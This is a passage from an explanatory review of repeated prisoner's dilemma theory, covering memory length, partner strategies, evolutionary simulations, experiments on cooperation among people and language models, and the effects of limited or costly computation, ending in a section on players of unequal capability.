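This strategy needs slightly more information than tit-for-tat because it depends on the player's own last move as well as the opponent's. It also has the same weakness as Forgiver, Claude Sonnet 4's strategy. With these payoffs, always defecting against it does as well as cooperating in an endless game, and slightly better if the game may stop.

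The strategies that Pal and colleagues reconstructed for language models would respond to a mistake in different ways. GPT-4o's grim trigger would lead to lasting defection. Two copies of Forgiver would alternate as tit-for-tat players do until another mistake restored cooperation. When asked what to do after exploiting the other player, GPT-5 chose to defect nearly half the time. If two copies of GPT-5 are playing, that choice makes both defect once and then return to cooperation, so they would usually recover within a few rounds.

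### How much forgiveness is safe

Theorists call a strategy memory-n if it depends on both players' moves in the last n rounds, and reactive-n if it depends only on the opponent's. Tit-for-tat is reactive-1 and win-stay lose-shift is memory-1. To sustain cooperation, a strategy must forgive enough to recover from mistakes but not so much that opponents can exploit it. Partner strategies prevent exploitation because no opponent can do better against them than by cooperating.

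In *Conditional cooperation with longer memory*, Glynatsi, Akin and colleagues (2024) worked out which reactive strategies are partners. Their main case is the donation game, a simple prisoner's dilemma in which a player who cooperates loses c and the other player gains a larger benefit b. The game repeats forever, and the players care about their average payoff.

With one round of memory, a partner must always cooperate after cooperation, and it may cooperate after a defection with probability at most 1 − c/b. This limit holds because a defection saves the opponent c now, so it must lower the opponent's payoff by at least c in the next round. If b is twice c, a partner can forgive up to half of all defections. Generous tit-for-tat is the strategy that forgives exactly as often as this limit allows.

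Glynatsi and colleagues proved that against a player who looks only at your last n moves, you gain nothing by considering anything except your own last n moves. To check whether a longer-memory strategy is a partner, it is therefore enough to test it against a limited number of fixed patterns. When n = 2, the only patterns needed are constant defection and alternating between defection and cooperation.

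Let p be the probability that the strategy cooperates when the only defection it remembers came in the last round, and q the probability when it came the round before. Over two rounds, an alternating opponent receives the benefit with these probabilities and pays the cost once, for a total of (p + q)b − c. Steady cooperation would have earned 2(b − c). Alternating does not pay as long as

(p + q)/2 ≤ 1 − c/(2b).

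If the benefit b is twice the cost c, the strategy can cooperate, on average, three quarters of the time after one defection in the last two rounds and half of the time after two. "Tit-for-two-tats," which defects only after two defections in a row, recovers from a single mistake immediately. But it breaks this rule whatever the value of c, because an opponent that alternates between cooperating and defecting gets the benefit every round and bears the cost only every second round.

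The rule extends to any memory length for strategies that simply count defections. After k defections in the last n rounds, a partner may cooperate with probability at most

1 − (k/n)(c/b).

With ten rounds of memory and b = 2c, a player can deter defection by lowering its probability of cooperating by only 5 percentage points for each defection it remembers. Because this small penalty lasts for ten rounds, a player with a long memory can punish one defection lightly and still deter repeated defection.

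Partner strategies exist at every memory length, and they remain effective against opponents with longer memories. William Press and Freeman Dyson showed that longer memory gives no advantage against a fixed short-memory opponent. If longer memory helps cooperation, it must make cooperation easier to reach or harder to disrupt.

### Memory in evolving populations

Baek, Jeong and colleagues (2016), in *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity*, simulated evolution in populations of 100 players in which 1% of moves went wrong. Strategies that earned more tended to spread, and players occasionally tried new ones.

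When players knew only the opponent's last move and could not randomise, the population cycled between strategies. Tit-for-tat spread among defectors. Unconditional cooperators then replaced tit-for-tat because they did not keep retaliating after a mistake, but defectors exploited them. In one case Baek and colleagues worked through, the population consisted of constant defectors 62% of the time.

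When players also took their own last move into account, they could use win-stay lose-shift, which broke the cycle. This strategy resists replacement by unconditional cooperators because it exploits them. After defecting by accident and earning the highest payoff, it keeps defecting. When cooperators gave up little relative to the benefit they provided, win-stay lose-shift was the most common strategy, at 26% of the time compared with 11% for constant defection, and under strong selection it came close to 100%. When they gave up more than half of that benefit, constant defection was again the most common. Randomising helped players who knew only the opponent's last move, because it made generous tit-for-tat possible, but populations that used both players' last moves were still generally more cooperative.

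In these simulations, the extra information came from the same round. Glynatsi and colleagues instead lengthened memory from one round to two and three. Their populations started with constant defectors, and each new strategy had random probabilities of cooperating. Cooperation became common only when partner strategies did, and it increased with memory length. This is probably partly because, when cooperators give up little, longer memory increases the share of possible strategies that are partners relative to the share that lock players into mutual defection. A random new strategy is then more likely to be close to a partner strategy.

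The gain was much smaller for strategies that only count how often the opponent cooperated. Glynatsi, Nowak and Hilbe (2024) described it as negligible in a preprint with the same title, and as considerably dampened in the published version. The order of moves evidently matters, which is surprising because the equilibrium condition for two rounds treats p and q alike. The strategies that evolved were nevertheless more likely to defect if the opponent had defected in the last round than if the defection was a round older. New strategies are rarely perfect partners, and Glynatsi and colleagues found that among those that come close, the ones that punish without delay survive better. A strategy that only counts cannot tell a recent defection from an older one, so it has to respond to both in the same way.

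Sun, Su and Wang (2025), in *Evolutionary dynamics of memory-based strategies in repeated and structured social interactions*, developed a framework for any memory length and for players who meet only their neighbours in a network. They summarise each family of strategies in one number, L. Selection favours cooperation in the repeated game once the benefit-to-cost ratio of cooperation, b/c, exceeds L, on any network where a large enough benefit would favour cooperation even in one-round games. In endless games without errors, L is 5 for strategies that follow the opponent's last move without randomising and about 2.2 for those that use both players' last moves. L falls further as memory lengthens.

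The advantage of longer memory depends on how long the game is likely to last and, even more, on the error rate. If the game will probably end soon, shorter memories do better because there is little history to use. With any error rate above zero, repetition no longer helps strategies that respond only to the opponent's last move without randomising, such as tit-for-tat. When errors are frequent, players also do better by ignoring their own past moves.

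Memory of payoffs has a similar effect. In *Evolution of reciprocity with limited payoff memory* (2024), players use remembered payoffs to decide whether to change strategy, and those with perfect memory cooperate more than those with limited memory.

### A longer record for people

*Limited memory optimizes cooperation in social dilemma experiments* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) tested how memory affects cooperation among 368 university students. Students played 150 rounds in groups of eight, each time with a randomly chosen partner. Because it is hard to make people forget, partners were anonymous, so students couldn't rely on their own memory of past meetings. Instead, a screen showed them what they and their current partner had done in their last 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 meetings. The payoffs were 3, 2, 1 and 0.

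When students saw no record of past meetings, cooperation fell to about 10%. With a record of any length, it eventually rose above 50%. It was highest when students saw two past meetings, at about 60% over the last 70 rounds. That rate was significantly higher than with no record or with four meetings, but not significantly higher than with one or three. The experiment therefore suggests that four was too many, but it doesn't establish that two is best.

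Students who saw unbroken cooperation were less likely to defect when the record was longer. But students who saw only defection were less willing to try cooperating again when the record covered more than one meeting. Overall, defections influenced students more than cooperative moves did.

Ma and colleagues combined both effects in a formula for players who cooperate conditionally. With their fitted values, a player who sees only cooperation cooperates again 70% of the time with a one-round record, 91% with two rounds and 99% with four. If half of the partner's recorded moves are defections, the player cooperates 80% of the time with two rounds and 76% with four. The formula reproduces the peak at two rounds, but it has two adjustable parameters and was fitted to only four average cooperation rates, so the good fit is weak evidence for this explanation.

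According to Ma and colleagues, people become harsher as the record of past rounds grows, even when the share of defections stays the same. A partner strategy that counts defections can instead respond only to their share, treating two in four the same as one in two.

### Language models with long records

*The Memory Curse* reports a much larger test of this kind. Its researchers used seven open models, the smallest with 7 billion parameters and the largest with 120 billion. Copies of one model played each other for up to 500 rounds, three times in each condition. The prompt stated that there was a 99% chance of another round, asked the model to maximise its long-run total, and told it to reason in writing before each move. The table gives some of the cooperation rates by the number of past rounds that the models could see:

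| Model and game | 0 | 1 | 2 | 10 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B, prisoner's dilemma | 3% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, prisoner's dilemma | 42% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, prisoner's dilemma | 47% | 99% | 92% | 23% | 21% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, trust game | 3% | 83% | 93% | 58% | 7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, trust game | 0% | 100% | 51% | 33% | 7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, public goods game | 3% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

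As theory predicts, remembering one round raised cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. Cooperation rose from between 3% and 82% without any history to at least 99% in all seven models. But as the record grew from 2 to 80 rounds, cooperation fell in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, and stayed above 90% in the other 10. GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell from 92.1% to 20.6%. Most of that drop occurred within the first five rounds of history, so difficulty with long prompts alone is unlikely to explain it.

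The 18 cases vary widely. Mistral-7B's cooperation in the trust game fell by only 3 percentage points, while GPT-OSS-120B's fell by 85. In the traveler's dilemma, two players each claim between 2 and 5 points. Both receive the lower claim, and the player who made it also takes 2 points from the other. Only a claim of 5 counts as cooperation. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's cooperation rate fell from 89% to 8%, but its average earnings fell only from 4.85 to 3.97, which suggests that the two copies of the model mostly moved from claiming 5 to claiming 4.

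Five of the seven models cooperated almost without exception in the prisoner's dilemma once they had any history, so their records contained practically no defections to forgive. Their steady cooperation as the record grew longer therefore does not show that they forgive. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B in the public goods game is a better example of forgiveness, because some of its copies did defect and the overall cooperation rate still stayed above 97%.

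### What causes the decline

The researchers ran several further tests to find out why longer records did harm. In one, they kept the trust game record at 80 rounds but replaced all but the latest few with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. When 78 of the 80 rounds were invented, cooperation recovered substantially in all five models tested, and it recovered less when more of the real record remained. Since the record's length stayed the same, the decline in cooperation must come from what the record contains. This does not make the models' response irrational, because a sensible reciprocator would also trust a partner more after reading about 78 cooperative rounds.

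Another test paired copies of the same model that saw different numbers of past rounds. In the trust game, a copy of Llama-4-Scout that saw 2 rounds cooperated 32% of the time, while its partner, which saw 80, cooperated 4% of the time. The players' roles might explain part of this gap, because the trust game gives them different payoffs. In the public goods game, however, all three players have the same role, and a GPT-OSS-20B copy with a short record still cooperated 33 percentage points more than its two partners with long records. A long record therefore makes the player that reads it less cooperative, even when others in the same match are trying to restore trust.

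The researchers removed the written reasoning to test whether deliberation makes the decline worse. In one case, Llama-3.3-70B with an 80-round record always cooperated in the trust game when it answered directly, but only 7% of the time when it reasoned first. The researchers suggest that written reasoning lets a model list past defections, which it then uses to justify retaliation.

Reasoning cannot be the whole cause, though. Without it, GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation rate still fell from 96.8% to 25.3% in the prisoner's dilemma, and GPT-OSS-120B's fell from 91% to 2% in the trust game. Some of the stability without reasoning was also unconditional cooperation, which any defector could exploit. In the prisoner's dilemma without reasoning, all seven models cooperated at least 87% of the time even when they could see no history.

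The last test examined the models' reasoning, which contained more words about the future, such as "long-term" and "reputation", relative to words about risk and past patterns where cooperation held up. This language could cause cooperation or merely result from it, since a model that has decided to defect has less reason to write about mutual benefit. The researchers therefore fine-tuned Mistral-7B on examples of forward-looking reasoning from the public goods game. Fine-tuning raised its cooperation rates with an 80-round record from 17–85% to 96–100% across the four games, although the training examples came from only one of them.

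This shows that training can remove the decline and that the effect carries over to other games. It is less clear whether the model learned to weigh the future or to cooperate whatever happens, because 98% of the training examples ended in cooperation, even though the researchers selected them for their reasoning and not for their moves. The two would look the same in matches between copies of the model, but a match against a constant defector could reveal the difference, because a model that weighs the future would soon stop cooperating.

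### Good and bad uses of memory

The results of the simulations and the language model experiments seem to conflict, but only the simulations eliminate players that use memory badly. In the simulations, an unforgiving strategy earns less and dies out. A player with a long memory can also use any short-memory strategy by ignoring the older rounds, so selection can keep whatever works. The language models undergo no such selection. GPT-OSS-20B earned an average of 199 points a round in the prisoner's dilemma with a one-round record and 114 with an 80-round record, but its habits came from training on other things, and the low score did not lead it to ignore the other 79 rounds.

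The theory also indicates how far those habits are from good ones. The prisoner's dilemma in *The Memory Curse* is a donation game in which a player who cooperates gives up 100 points and the other player receives 200. If players remember the last 80 rounds and the game has a 1% chance of ending after each round, a partner that counts defections has to lower its probability of cooperating by only about 0.9 percentage points per defection to remove the gain from defecting. After a single mistake, two such players would make fewer than three further defections on average before cooperation returned. Even after 80 defections in a row, such a partner would cooperate about 27% of the time, which is more often than GPT-OSS-20B cooperated with a copy of itself.

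The two kinds of evidence also hardly overlap in memory length. Glynatsi and colleagues simulated memories of up to three rounds, and in the prisoner's dilemma six of the seven language models still cooperated at least 97% of the time with records that short. Nobody has shown by simulation that good strategies would evolve with 80 rounds of memory. The search would be far harder because the number of possible strategies grows so quickly. Counting only strategies that do not randomise, there are 16 with one round of memory, 65,536 with two, and about 18 billion billion with three.

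## Limits and costs of computation

The number of possible strategies is very large even in short games. Halpern (2008), in *Computer Science and Game Theory*, puts it at 2^(2^n − 1) for a prisoner's dilemma of n rounds, which is a 308-digit number for ten rounds. Neyman notes in *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata* that writing out the number for a hundred rounds would take more digits than there are letters in all the world's books.

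No player can compare so many strategies, and many are too complicated for anyone to carry out. Some theorists model this by limiting how complicated a strategy may be, and others by allowing any strategy but penalizing complexity. Limits protect cooperation, while penalties mostly undermine it. This difference arises partly because theorists have usually applied limits to games with a known end and penalties to games without one.

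### Strategies as machines

A finite automaton has a fixed set of states, one of which is the starting state. Each state has a move attached to it, and a rule gives the next state for each move the opponent might make. Tit-for-tat starts in a cooperating state and stays there while the opponent cooperates. A defection sends it to a defecting state, where it remains until the opponent cooperates again. Grim trigger and win-stay lose-shift also have two states each, and the three strategies differ only in how they leave the defecting state:

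| Strategy | Cooperating, opponent cooperates | Cooperating, opponent defects | Defecting, opponent cooperates | Defecting, opponent defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | Stay | Switch | Switch | Stay |
| Grim trigger | Stay | Switch | Stay | Stay |
| Win-stay lose-shift | Stay | Switch | Stay | Switch |

Always cooperate and always defect need one state each. A strategy that punishes a defection for three rounds and then forgives it needs four.

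The number of states is a different measure from the length of memory. A machine with three states can ignore the opponent's first defection and punish the second one forever, even if thousands of rounds lie between them. A strategy that depends only on the last 80 rounds can't do this, because the first defection may no longer be among them when the second occurs. However, a memory-n strategy that does not randomise needs at most 4^n states, because the two players' moves can combine in four ways in each remembered round.

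### Too few states to count

Suppose two players play the ten-round game with the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, and each must choose a machine with at most nine states before the game starts. If both choose grim trigger, they earn 30 points each. A player can do better against grim trigger only by cooperating for nine rounds and defecting in the tenth.

A machine that faces a steady cooperator receives the same input every round, so it can track the round only through its own state. To cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the tenth, it needs nine different cooperating states and a tenth state that defects. With fewer states, it would return to an earlier cooperating state and repeat the same loop until the game ended. A nine-state machine that defects must first do so by round 9, which earns no more than cooperating throughout. Two grim triggers are therefore a Nash equilibrium when machines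 are limited to nine states, but not when a tenth is available. The same argument applies to longer games if each machine has fewer states than the game has rounds.

Tit-for-tat does not work as well here, because its punishment is so mild that a machine can gain by defecting even if it counts the rounds only roughly. A five-state machine that repeatedly cooperates four times and then defects once will defect in rounds 5 and 10. Defecting in round 5 loses it 1 point, since it gets 5 and then 0 instead of 3 and 3, but defecting in round 10, the last round, gains it 2. It ends with 31 points, compared with 30 for cooperating throughout.

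### Filling up larger machines

*Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (Abraham Neyman, 1985) shows that cooperation can survive even when the players' machines have far more states than the game has rounds, and so can count to the last round. For any whole number k and a long enough game of T rounds, if the limit on each machine is between T^(1/k) and T^k states, there is an equilibrium in which both players' average payoffs are within 1/k of the payoff for mutual cooperation. If a million rounds is long enough for k = 2, for example, the limits can be anywhere from a thousand to a trillion states, and both players average at least 2.5 points a round, compared with 3 for mutual cooperation. A larger k brings the averages closer to 3 and widens the range of sizes, but the game may then have to be longer, and the theorem doesn't specify how long.

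A machine with a trillion states could easily count to a million, but the equilibrium requires it to use those states to remember earlier moves. *Game Theory with Costly Computation* (Halpern and Pass, 2008) describes how the players make random moves for a short stretch of the game and have to remember them. Forty moves can form about a trillion different sequences, so a machine that has to tell them all apart needs about a trillion states for that alone. If it gives up some of those states to make room for a counter, it will confuse some sequences, later play will expose the confusion, and the other player will respond by defecting. The forty random rounds hardly affect a player's average payoff over a million rounds.

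This trick has a limit because each further random move only doubles the number of states it ties up. If the machines' size grows exponentially with the length of the game, filling them takes up a sizeable part of the game. Halpern reports two results by Christos Papadimitriou and Mihalis Yannakakis. When both players have at least 2^(n−1) states in a game of n rounds, the only equilibrium is defection in every round. That threshold is the number of different sequences of moves an opponent can have made before the last round, which is 512 in a ten-round game. If at least one player has fewer than 2^(n/132) states, both can achieve near-full cooperation in a long enough game, averaging more than 2.9 points. The first threshold doubles with each added round and the second only every 132 rounds, so these results leave a wide range of sizes undecided.

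Neyman later generalised the theorem to other two-player games in *Finitely Repeated Games with Finite Automata*. If at least one machine's size grows less than exponentially with the length of the game, and neither machine is too small, the equilibrium payoffs of a long finite game approach the full set that the folk theorem allows in an endless one. This does not require players to doubt each other, as in Kreps and colleagues' model, or to settle for slightly less than their best payoff, as in Radner's. Limiting computation therefore makes cooperation possible in a game with a known end but, as with the folk theorem, does not ensure it, because two one-state machines that always defect are still an equilibrium.

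The thresholds require little memory. A computer with b bits of memory can be in 2^b different states, so 2^(n−1) states take n − 1 bits, one for each of the opponent's earlier moves. For a game of a hundred rounds this is 99 bits, enough to store about thirteen letters of plain text. The comparison is loose, because most automata of that size would need a gigantic program, but a program that counts rounds and defects in the last one is tiny. By this measure, any present-day AI agent far exceeds the limit in games of ten or a hundred rounds. Lack of memory therefore can't explain why four of the five language models that Pal and colleagues tested still cooperated in the last of ten rounds.

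In 1986, Nimrod Megiddo and Avi Wigderson studied a different restriction. They replaced the automata with Turing machines, which combine a finite program with an unlimited tape for keeping notes, and limited the length of the program. According to *Equilibrium Thresholds in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with State Costs* (Muhammad and Joseph, 2026), cooperation remains sustainable under this restriction. A short program can use the tape to count very far, but it needs the number at which to stop. If that number must be part of the program, a severe enough limit leaves no room for it. The limit would have to be severe, since a million takes only twenty binary digits. It has no effect on a language model whose prompt gives the number of rounds.

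### Noise, and computation that takes time

Mor and Rosenschein, in *Time and the Prisoner's Dilemma*, object that cooperation of Neyman's kind depends on a pattern so complex that a machine needs all its capacity to follow it. They expect such a pattern to collapse under noise. If one random move gets lost, the players will remember different sequences, and each will mistake the other's next moves for a violation. Halpern and Pass similarly object that the strategies are too elaborate to explain why people cooperate. Both objections are serious for the million-round equilibrium but weaker for the nine-state one, where the players only have to follow grim trigger.

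Mor and Rosenschein study grim trigger when players have limited computing speed. Their game lasts for a fixed number of clock ticks, and each comparison a player makes takes one tick. A player who is still computing when the tick ends makes no move, and neither player earns anything for that tick. Grim trigger needs only one comparison per tick, to check the opponent's last move, so a player using it can move every tick. A player who wants to defect at the end must also compare a counter with the length of the game, which takes an extra tick.

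Over ten ticks with the usual payoffs, two grim triggers earn 30 points each. A player who counts does best by cooperating for eight ticks, pausing for one to check the count, and defecting in the last. But the pause is a violation under grim trigger, so the opponent also defects in the last tick, and the player earns only 24 + 0 + 1 = 25. Cooperation is an equilibrium because the players are too slow to gain by defecting at the end.

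This is simpler than filling a machine with random moves, but it doesn't solve the problem of noise, because one accidental defection or pause would set off grim trigger permanently. It also depends on a narrow range of speeds. The proof assumes that a player can't process the whole count within one tick, and that nobody has prepared a separate strategy for every possible length in advance. A somewhat faster player, or one with more prepared strategies, could defect in the last tick without pausing. In this model, as in those that limit the number of states, more computing power makes cooperation harder to sustain when the players know when the game ends.

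### Unused threats

Unlike a limit, a cost of computation can affect players who have capacity to spare. Rubinstein (1986), in *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied a minimal cost in a game that never ends. His players maximize their average payoff per round and prefer a machine with fewer states only when two machines earn the same. Without this preference, restricting the players to finite automata would leave the folk theorem practically intact, because there is no last round to count to and two states are enough for full cooperation.

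If players also prefer smaller machines, two grim triggers are no longer an equilibrium. They always cooperate with each other, so neither enters its defecting state. Either player can remove that state and still earn 3 points a round with a smaller machine. The smaller machine always cooperates, so the best reply is to defect and earn 5 points every round. Tit-for-tat fails for the same reason. Rubinstein compares the loss of the unused state to the decay of institutions and human abilities that nobody uses.

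A punishment can survive this pruning if the states that carry it out are also used in normal play. To find out which outcomes remain, Rubinstein defined a semi-perfect equilibrium, in which neither player wants to change machines at any point in the game, even after play has settled into a repeating cycle. He proved that both players must always change their moves at the same time within the cycle. If A switches from cooperation to defection while B repeats its move, B is using a separate state only to count a round. B could drop that state and use A's switch as the cue instead.

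With only two moves available, this leaves cycles in which the players always make the same move and cycles in which they always make opposite moves. Rubinstein showed that if a cycle of matching moves includes any cooperation, some player can gain by deviating, so constant defection is the only such cycle that can last. Cycles of opposite moves can last because the players can take turns exploiting each other. With the usual payoffs, strict alternation gives each player an average of 2.5 points per round.

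Turn-taking survives because punishing a player who refuses to cooperate requires no extra state. A player who is due to defect moves to its cooperating state only after the other has cooperated. If the other refuses, the player keeps defecting, and the one who refused gets 1 point a round. Each player therefore punishes with the same state it uses every other round to collect the 5 points.

### How much cost cooperation can bear

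Lasting mutual cooperation is still possible if the players choose their machines once and can't change them later. Dilip Abreu and Rubinstein showed this in 1988 for players who prefer higher payoffs and smaller machines. They also proved that a player facing a fixed machine with m states needs no more than m states to earn the highest possible average payoff. Two players who prefer smaller machines therefore have machines of the same size in equilibrium, and neither gains by building a larger one.

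Muhammad and Joseph calculated how large the cost can be in a model where a player's result is the average payoff per round minus a fixed charge for each state in the player's machine. They construct a "password" machine, which puts its punishment at the start of the game, where both players have to use it. In one version, the machine defects twice and then cooperates for good, as long as the other player does the same. If the other player makes any other move, the machine starts over.

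Removing the two defecting states no longer works, because a machine that cooperates from the start never gets the password right and earns nothing. A machine that always defects gets 1, 1 and 5 points over and over, since it keeps passing the two-round test and then failing the third. With λ as the charge per state, the comparison is between

3 − 3λ for the password machine and 7/3 − λ for always defecting,

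so cooperation is an equilibrium as long as λ is at most 1/3. The two defections at the start cost nothing in the long-run average. No other password length does better with these payoffs, and Muhammad and Joseph prove that no other type of machine does either. Putting the usual payoffs into their formulas gives the following thresholds:

| Charge per state, in points per round | Result |
|---|---|
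| 0 | Finite machines can produce essentially everything the folk theorem allows |
| Up to 1/3 | Lasting mutual cooperation can be a Nash equilibrium |
| Up to 1 | Strict turn-taking can be an equilibrium, even a semi-perfect one |
| Above 2 | Constant defection is the only equilibrium |

Turn-taking can thus be sustained at a charge three times as high as mutual cooperation can. The table is incomplete for charges between 1 and 2 points. Muhammad and Joseph conjecture that only constant defection is left there too. Their computer searches, which covered all pairs of machines with up to two states and a sample with three, are consistent with this. They also prove that any positive charge removes some of the folk theorem's outcomes. A charge of 0.1, for example, makes it pointless to have more than 41 states, which leaves a finite number of machines and therefore of outcomes.

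In an endless game, lowering the charge for computation helps cooperation, at least if the players have committed to a machine. If they can simplify their machines during play, a lower charge doesn't help, because both players would delete the password after two rounds, when they no longer need it. Mutual cooperation is then impossible whether the charge is 1/3 or one millionth.

How the modeller counts complexity also matters. In 1990, Jeffrey Banks and Rangarajan Sundaram counted the transitions between states as well as the states themselves, so a player could reduce complexity by no longer reacting to the opponent. According to Muhammad and Joseph, this left only equilibria in which players play a single-round equilibrium in every period. In the prisoner's dilemma, that means constant defection, which rules out both cooperation and turn-taking.

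Evolutionary models are much more favourable to cooperation. Ken Binmore and Larry Samuelson used the same tie-breaking preference for small machines in 1992, but asked which machines could resist newcomers in a population. Under their criterion, a stable outcome must give the two players the highest possible combined payoff, which here means full cooperation. In 1996 David Cooper instead subtracted a fixed amount from a player's payoff for each state in its machine. He found that stable strategies could come close to any payoff between mutual defection and mutual cooperation if the penalty was small enough. Matthijs van Veelen and Julián García extended this in 2019 to players who discount the future. Even in the endless game, then, whether favouring small machines undermines cooperation depends on whether individual players redesign their machines or selection in a population determines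 which machines survive.

The penalty for complexity in these models may also not match what real agents face. Rubinstein's model penalizes players for every state in their strategy, whether they use it or not, and his argument against grim trigger depends on this. A computer program mostly uses computation for the steps it executes, so an instruction to defect after a defection uses almost none until someone defects. Rubinstein's argument fits training better than it fits running a finished program. An agent that meets only cooperators while it learns gets no practice at punishing, and may lose the ability or never acquire it.

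### A charge for memory in a finite game

Halpern and Pass reach the opposite conclusion about penalties for computation in a game with a known end. Their players choose programs, and any program that stores information between rounds incurs a fixed penalty. Before each move, the player receives the opponent's last move as a signal. Tit-for-tat only has to repeat that signal, so it stores nothing and avoids the penalty.

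The game has N rounds. In each round, mutual cooperation earns each player 3 points and mutual defection −3, while defecting against a cooperator earns 5 and being exploited −5. A point in round m is worth δ^m, where δ is between 0.5 and 1. Against tit-for-tat, the best plan is to cooperate until the last round and then defect, which gains 2δ^N but requires memory to count the rounds. If using that memory reduces a player's payoff by at least 2δ^N, counting isn't worth it. Defecting earlier without counting is worse, because it gains 2 points and loses at least 6 in the next round. With this memory penalty and more than two rounds, two tit-for-tat players are therefore in equilibrium, and they cooperate in every round.

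With δ = 0.9, the charge must be at least 0.70 points in a ten-round game, but only about 0.01 in a 50-round game. Discounting shrinks the reward for defecting in the last round as the game gets longer, while the charge stays the same. However small the charge is, tit-for-tat is an equilibrium if the game is long enough.

Halpern and Pass reach a different result from Rubinstein because the two models penalize different things. In Rubinstein's model, tit-for-tat has two states and unconditional cooperation has one, so a player can reduce the penalty by giving up the threat to retaliate. Halpern and Pass treat both strategies as memoryless, so giving up the threat doesn't reduce the penalty. Their model penalizes only the counter that a player would need to exploit the end of the game.

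They also show that a cost of changing strategy can justify Radner's assumption that players settle for nearly the best payoff. For example, with the usual payoffs, staying with grim trigger is strictly best if finding and adopting a better strategy costs more than the 2 points it would gain.

Equilibria of this kind can break down as computers improve. Halpern and Pass observe that computers keep getting faster and cheaper, and they call an equilibrium computationally robust if it remains at least approximately an equilibrium after the players upgrade. Tit-for-tat can fail this test. In the ten-round game with δ = 0.9, a memory charge of 1 point is enough to prevent last-round defection. If new hardware halves the charge to 0.5, the charge is less than the 0.70 gain from defecting, and each player would do better to count rounds and defect in the last one. A longer game would restore the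 equilibrium, but further upgrades could break it again.

### Finding an equilibrium

The models so far penalize players for the computation needed to run a strategy but assume they already know which one to choose. This is reasonable in the two-player prisoner's dilemma, where grim trigger can be stated in a sentence and checked with a few lines of arithmetic. Michael Littman and Peter Stone used the folk theorem to design an algorithm that finds an equilibrium of any endlessly repeated two-player game in polynomial time, meaning the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the game. With two players, repetition makes the problem easier. Finding an equilibrium for a single round is as hard as any problem in a class called PPAD, whose problems always have a solution but no known fast method of finding it.

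*The Myth of the Folk Theorem* (Borgs, Chayes and colleagues, 2008) proves that a third player removes this advantage. It shows how to turn any single-round game into a repeated game with one more player, so that an approximate equilibrium of the repeated game yields an approximate equilibrium of the original. Finding equilibria in three-player repeated games is therefore at least as hard as finding them in two-player single-round games. Repeating a single-round equilibrium forever is an easy equilibrium to describe, but with three players even that one is hard to find.

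The difficulty in applying the folk theorem comes from punishment, because players must know how far they can hold down a deviator's payoff. This is a routine calculation in two-player games. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (2026) notes that finding the deviator's guaranteed payoff is NP-hard when several players must punish together and each randomises separately, so no known method can compute it quickly in general.

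Learning does not avoid the problem. Borgs and colleagues point out that, in general games with three or more players, no computationally efficient learning rule can be a best reply to itself. If everyone else adopts such a rule, some player may do better with a different one. This result applies to "no-regret" algorithms, which aim to do as well as the best fixed move would have done.

These results concern the worst case among all games. Many dilemmas with more than two players have an obvious punishment that players can find without a clever algorithm, such as everyone withholding contributions in a public goods game. The difficulty of finding an equilibrium would matter in irregular interactions among many parties. More computing power could help the players find one there, but it might not be cooperative.

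Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2013), in *The Truth Behind the Myth of the Folk Theorem*, accept the proof but dispute the conclusion. They argue that if efficient computation matters because players have limited computing power, the same limits should apply to a player looking for a profitable deviation. They restrict all players to polynomial-time programs and let those programs remember earlier calculations. Under these conditions, they give a polynomial-time method for finding an approximate equilibrium of an infinitely repeated game with discounting and any fixed number of players.

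The players follow an agreed sequence of moves, which can be a cooperative one. If one deviates, the others use their next moves to send each other an encrypted random number. The deviator sees every move but can't read the message. The punishers then feed the number into a program that generates moves they can coordinate exactly but that look random to the deviator. This lets them punish more effectively than they could by randomising separately, and it avoids the calculation that makes the original problem so hard. To make the threat credible, Halpern and colleagues also limit the length of the punishment and have the players change their keys regularly.

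Both results rely on unproved assumptions. The hardness result rules out a fast method only if some problems in PPAD have no fast solution, which *Hardness of Independent Learning and Sparse Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games* (2023) describes as widely believed. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* cites the three-player result as current. The method of Halpern and colleagues requires secure public-key encryption. Nobody has refuted either assumption, but both would fail if P equalled NP, that is, if every problem whose solutions are easy to check were also easy to solve.

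More computation has mixed effects in this endless game. To coordinate the punishment, the players need enough of it to encrypt their messages and remember their keys. But a deviator with enough computing power to break the encryption could predict the punishers' moves and choose the best reply to each, and the agreed sequence might then no longer be worth following.

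## Players of unequal capability

A player who alone gains computing power can profit from it, for example by breaking the punishers' encryption. In simpler games, the stronger player often needs an enormous lead to profit. Theorists have measured that lead most precisely in zero-sum games, where one player's gain is always the other's loss. Their results also show how severely a stronger player can punish a weaker one in a dilemma.

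### Predicting a smaller machine

In matching pennies, players A and B each show heads or tails. B wins a point from A if the coins match, and A wins a point from B if they differ. In a single round, A's only safe plan is to toss the coin, which makes the expected result zero. Now suppose the game repeats forever and each player uses a finite automaton, A's with n states and B's with a larger number, m. B wants to use the extra states to predict A's moves.

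Ben-Porath (1991), in *Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, proved that a larger machine can win in the long run only if it is exponentially larger than its opponent. If B's machine has m states, A's has n, and m grows more slowly than exponentially in n, for example as n squared or n to the tenth power, the result of the repeated game approaches that of a single round as the machines grow. In matching pennies that result is zero, so B's advantage disappears.

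A can defend itself by tossing a coin n times before the game and building a machine that repeats the resulting sequence, whatever B does. Suppose A has 1,000 states, so that n is 1,000, and B has a million. B's machine starts each lap of the sequence in one of its million states. From any given state, its chance of predicting at least 600 of the 1,000 tosses is about 1 in 7 billion. The chance that any of the million states does this well is therefore at most about 1 in 7,000. If none does, B never predicts 60% of a lap correctly, however long the game lasts.

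B could predict everything after the first lap if it could remember that lap. But there are 2^1000 possible sequences, and a million states can only tell apart sequences of about 20 tosses.

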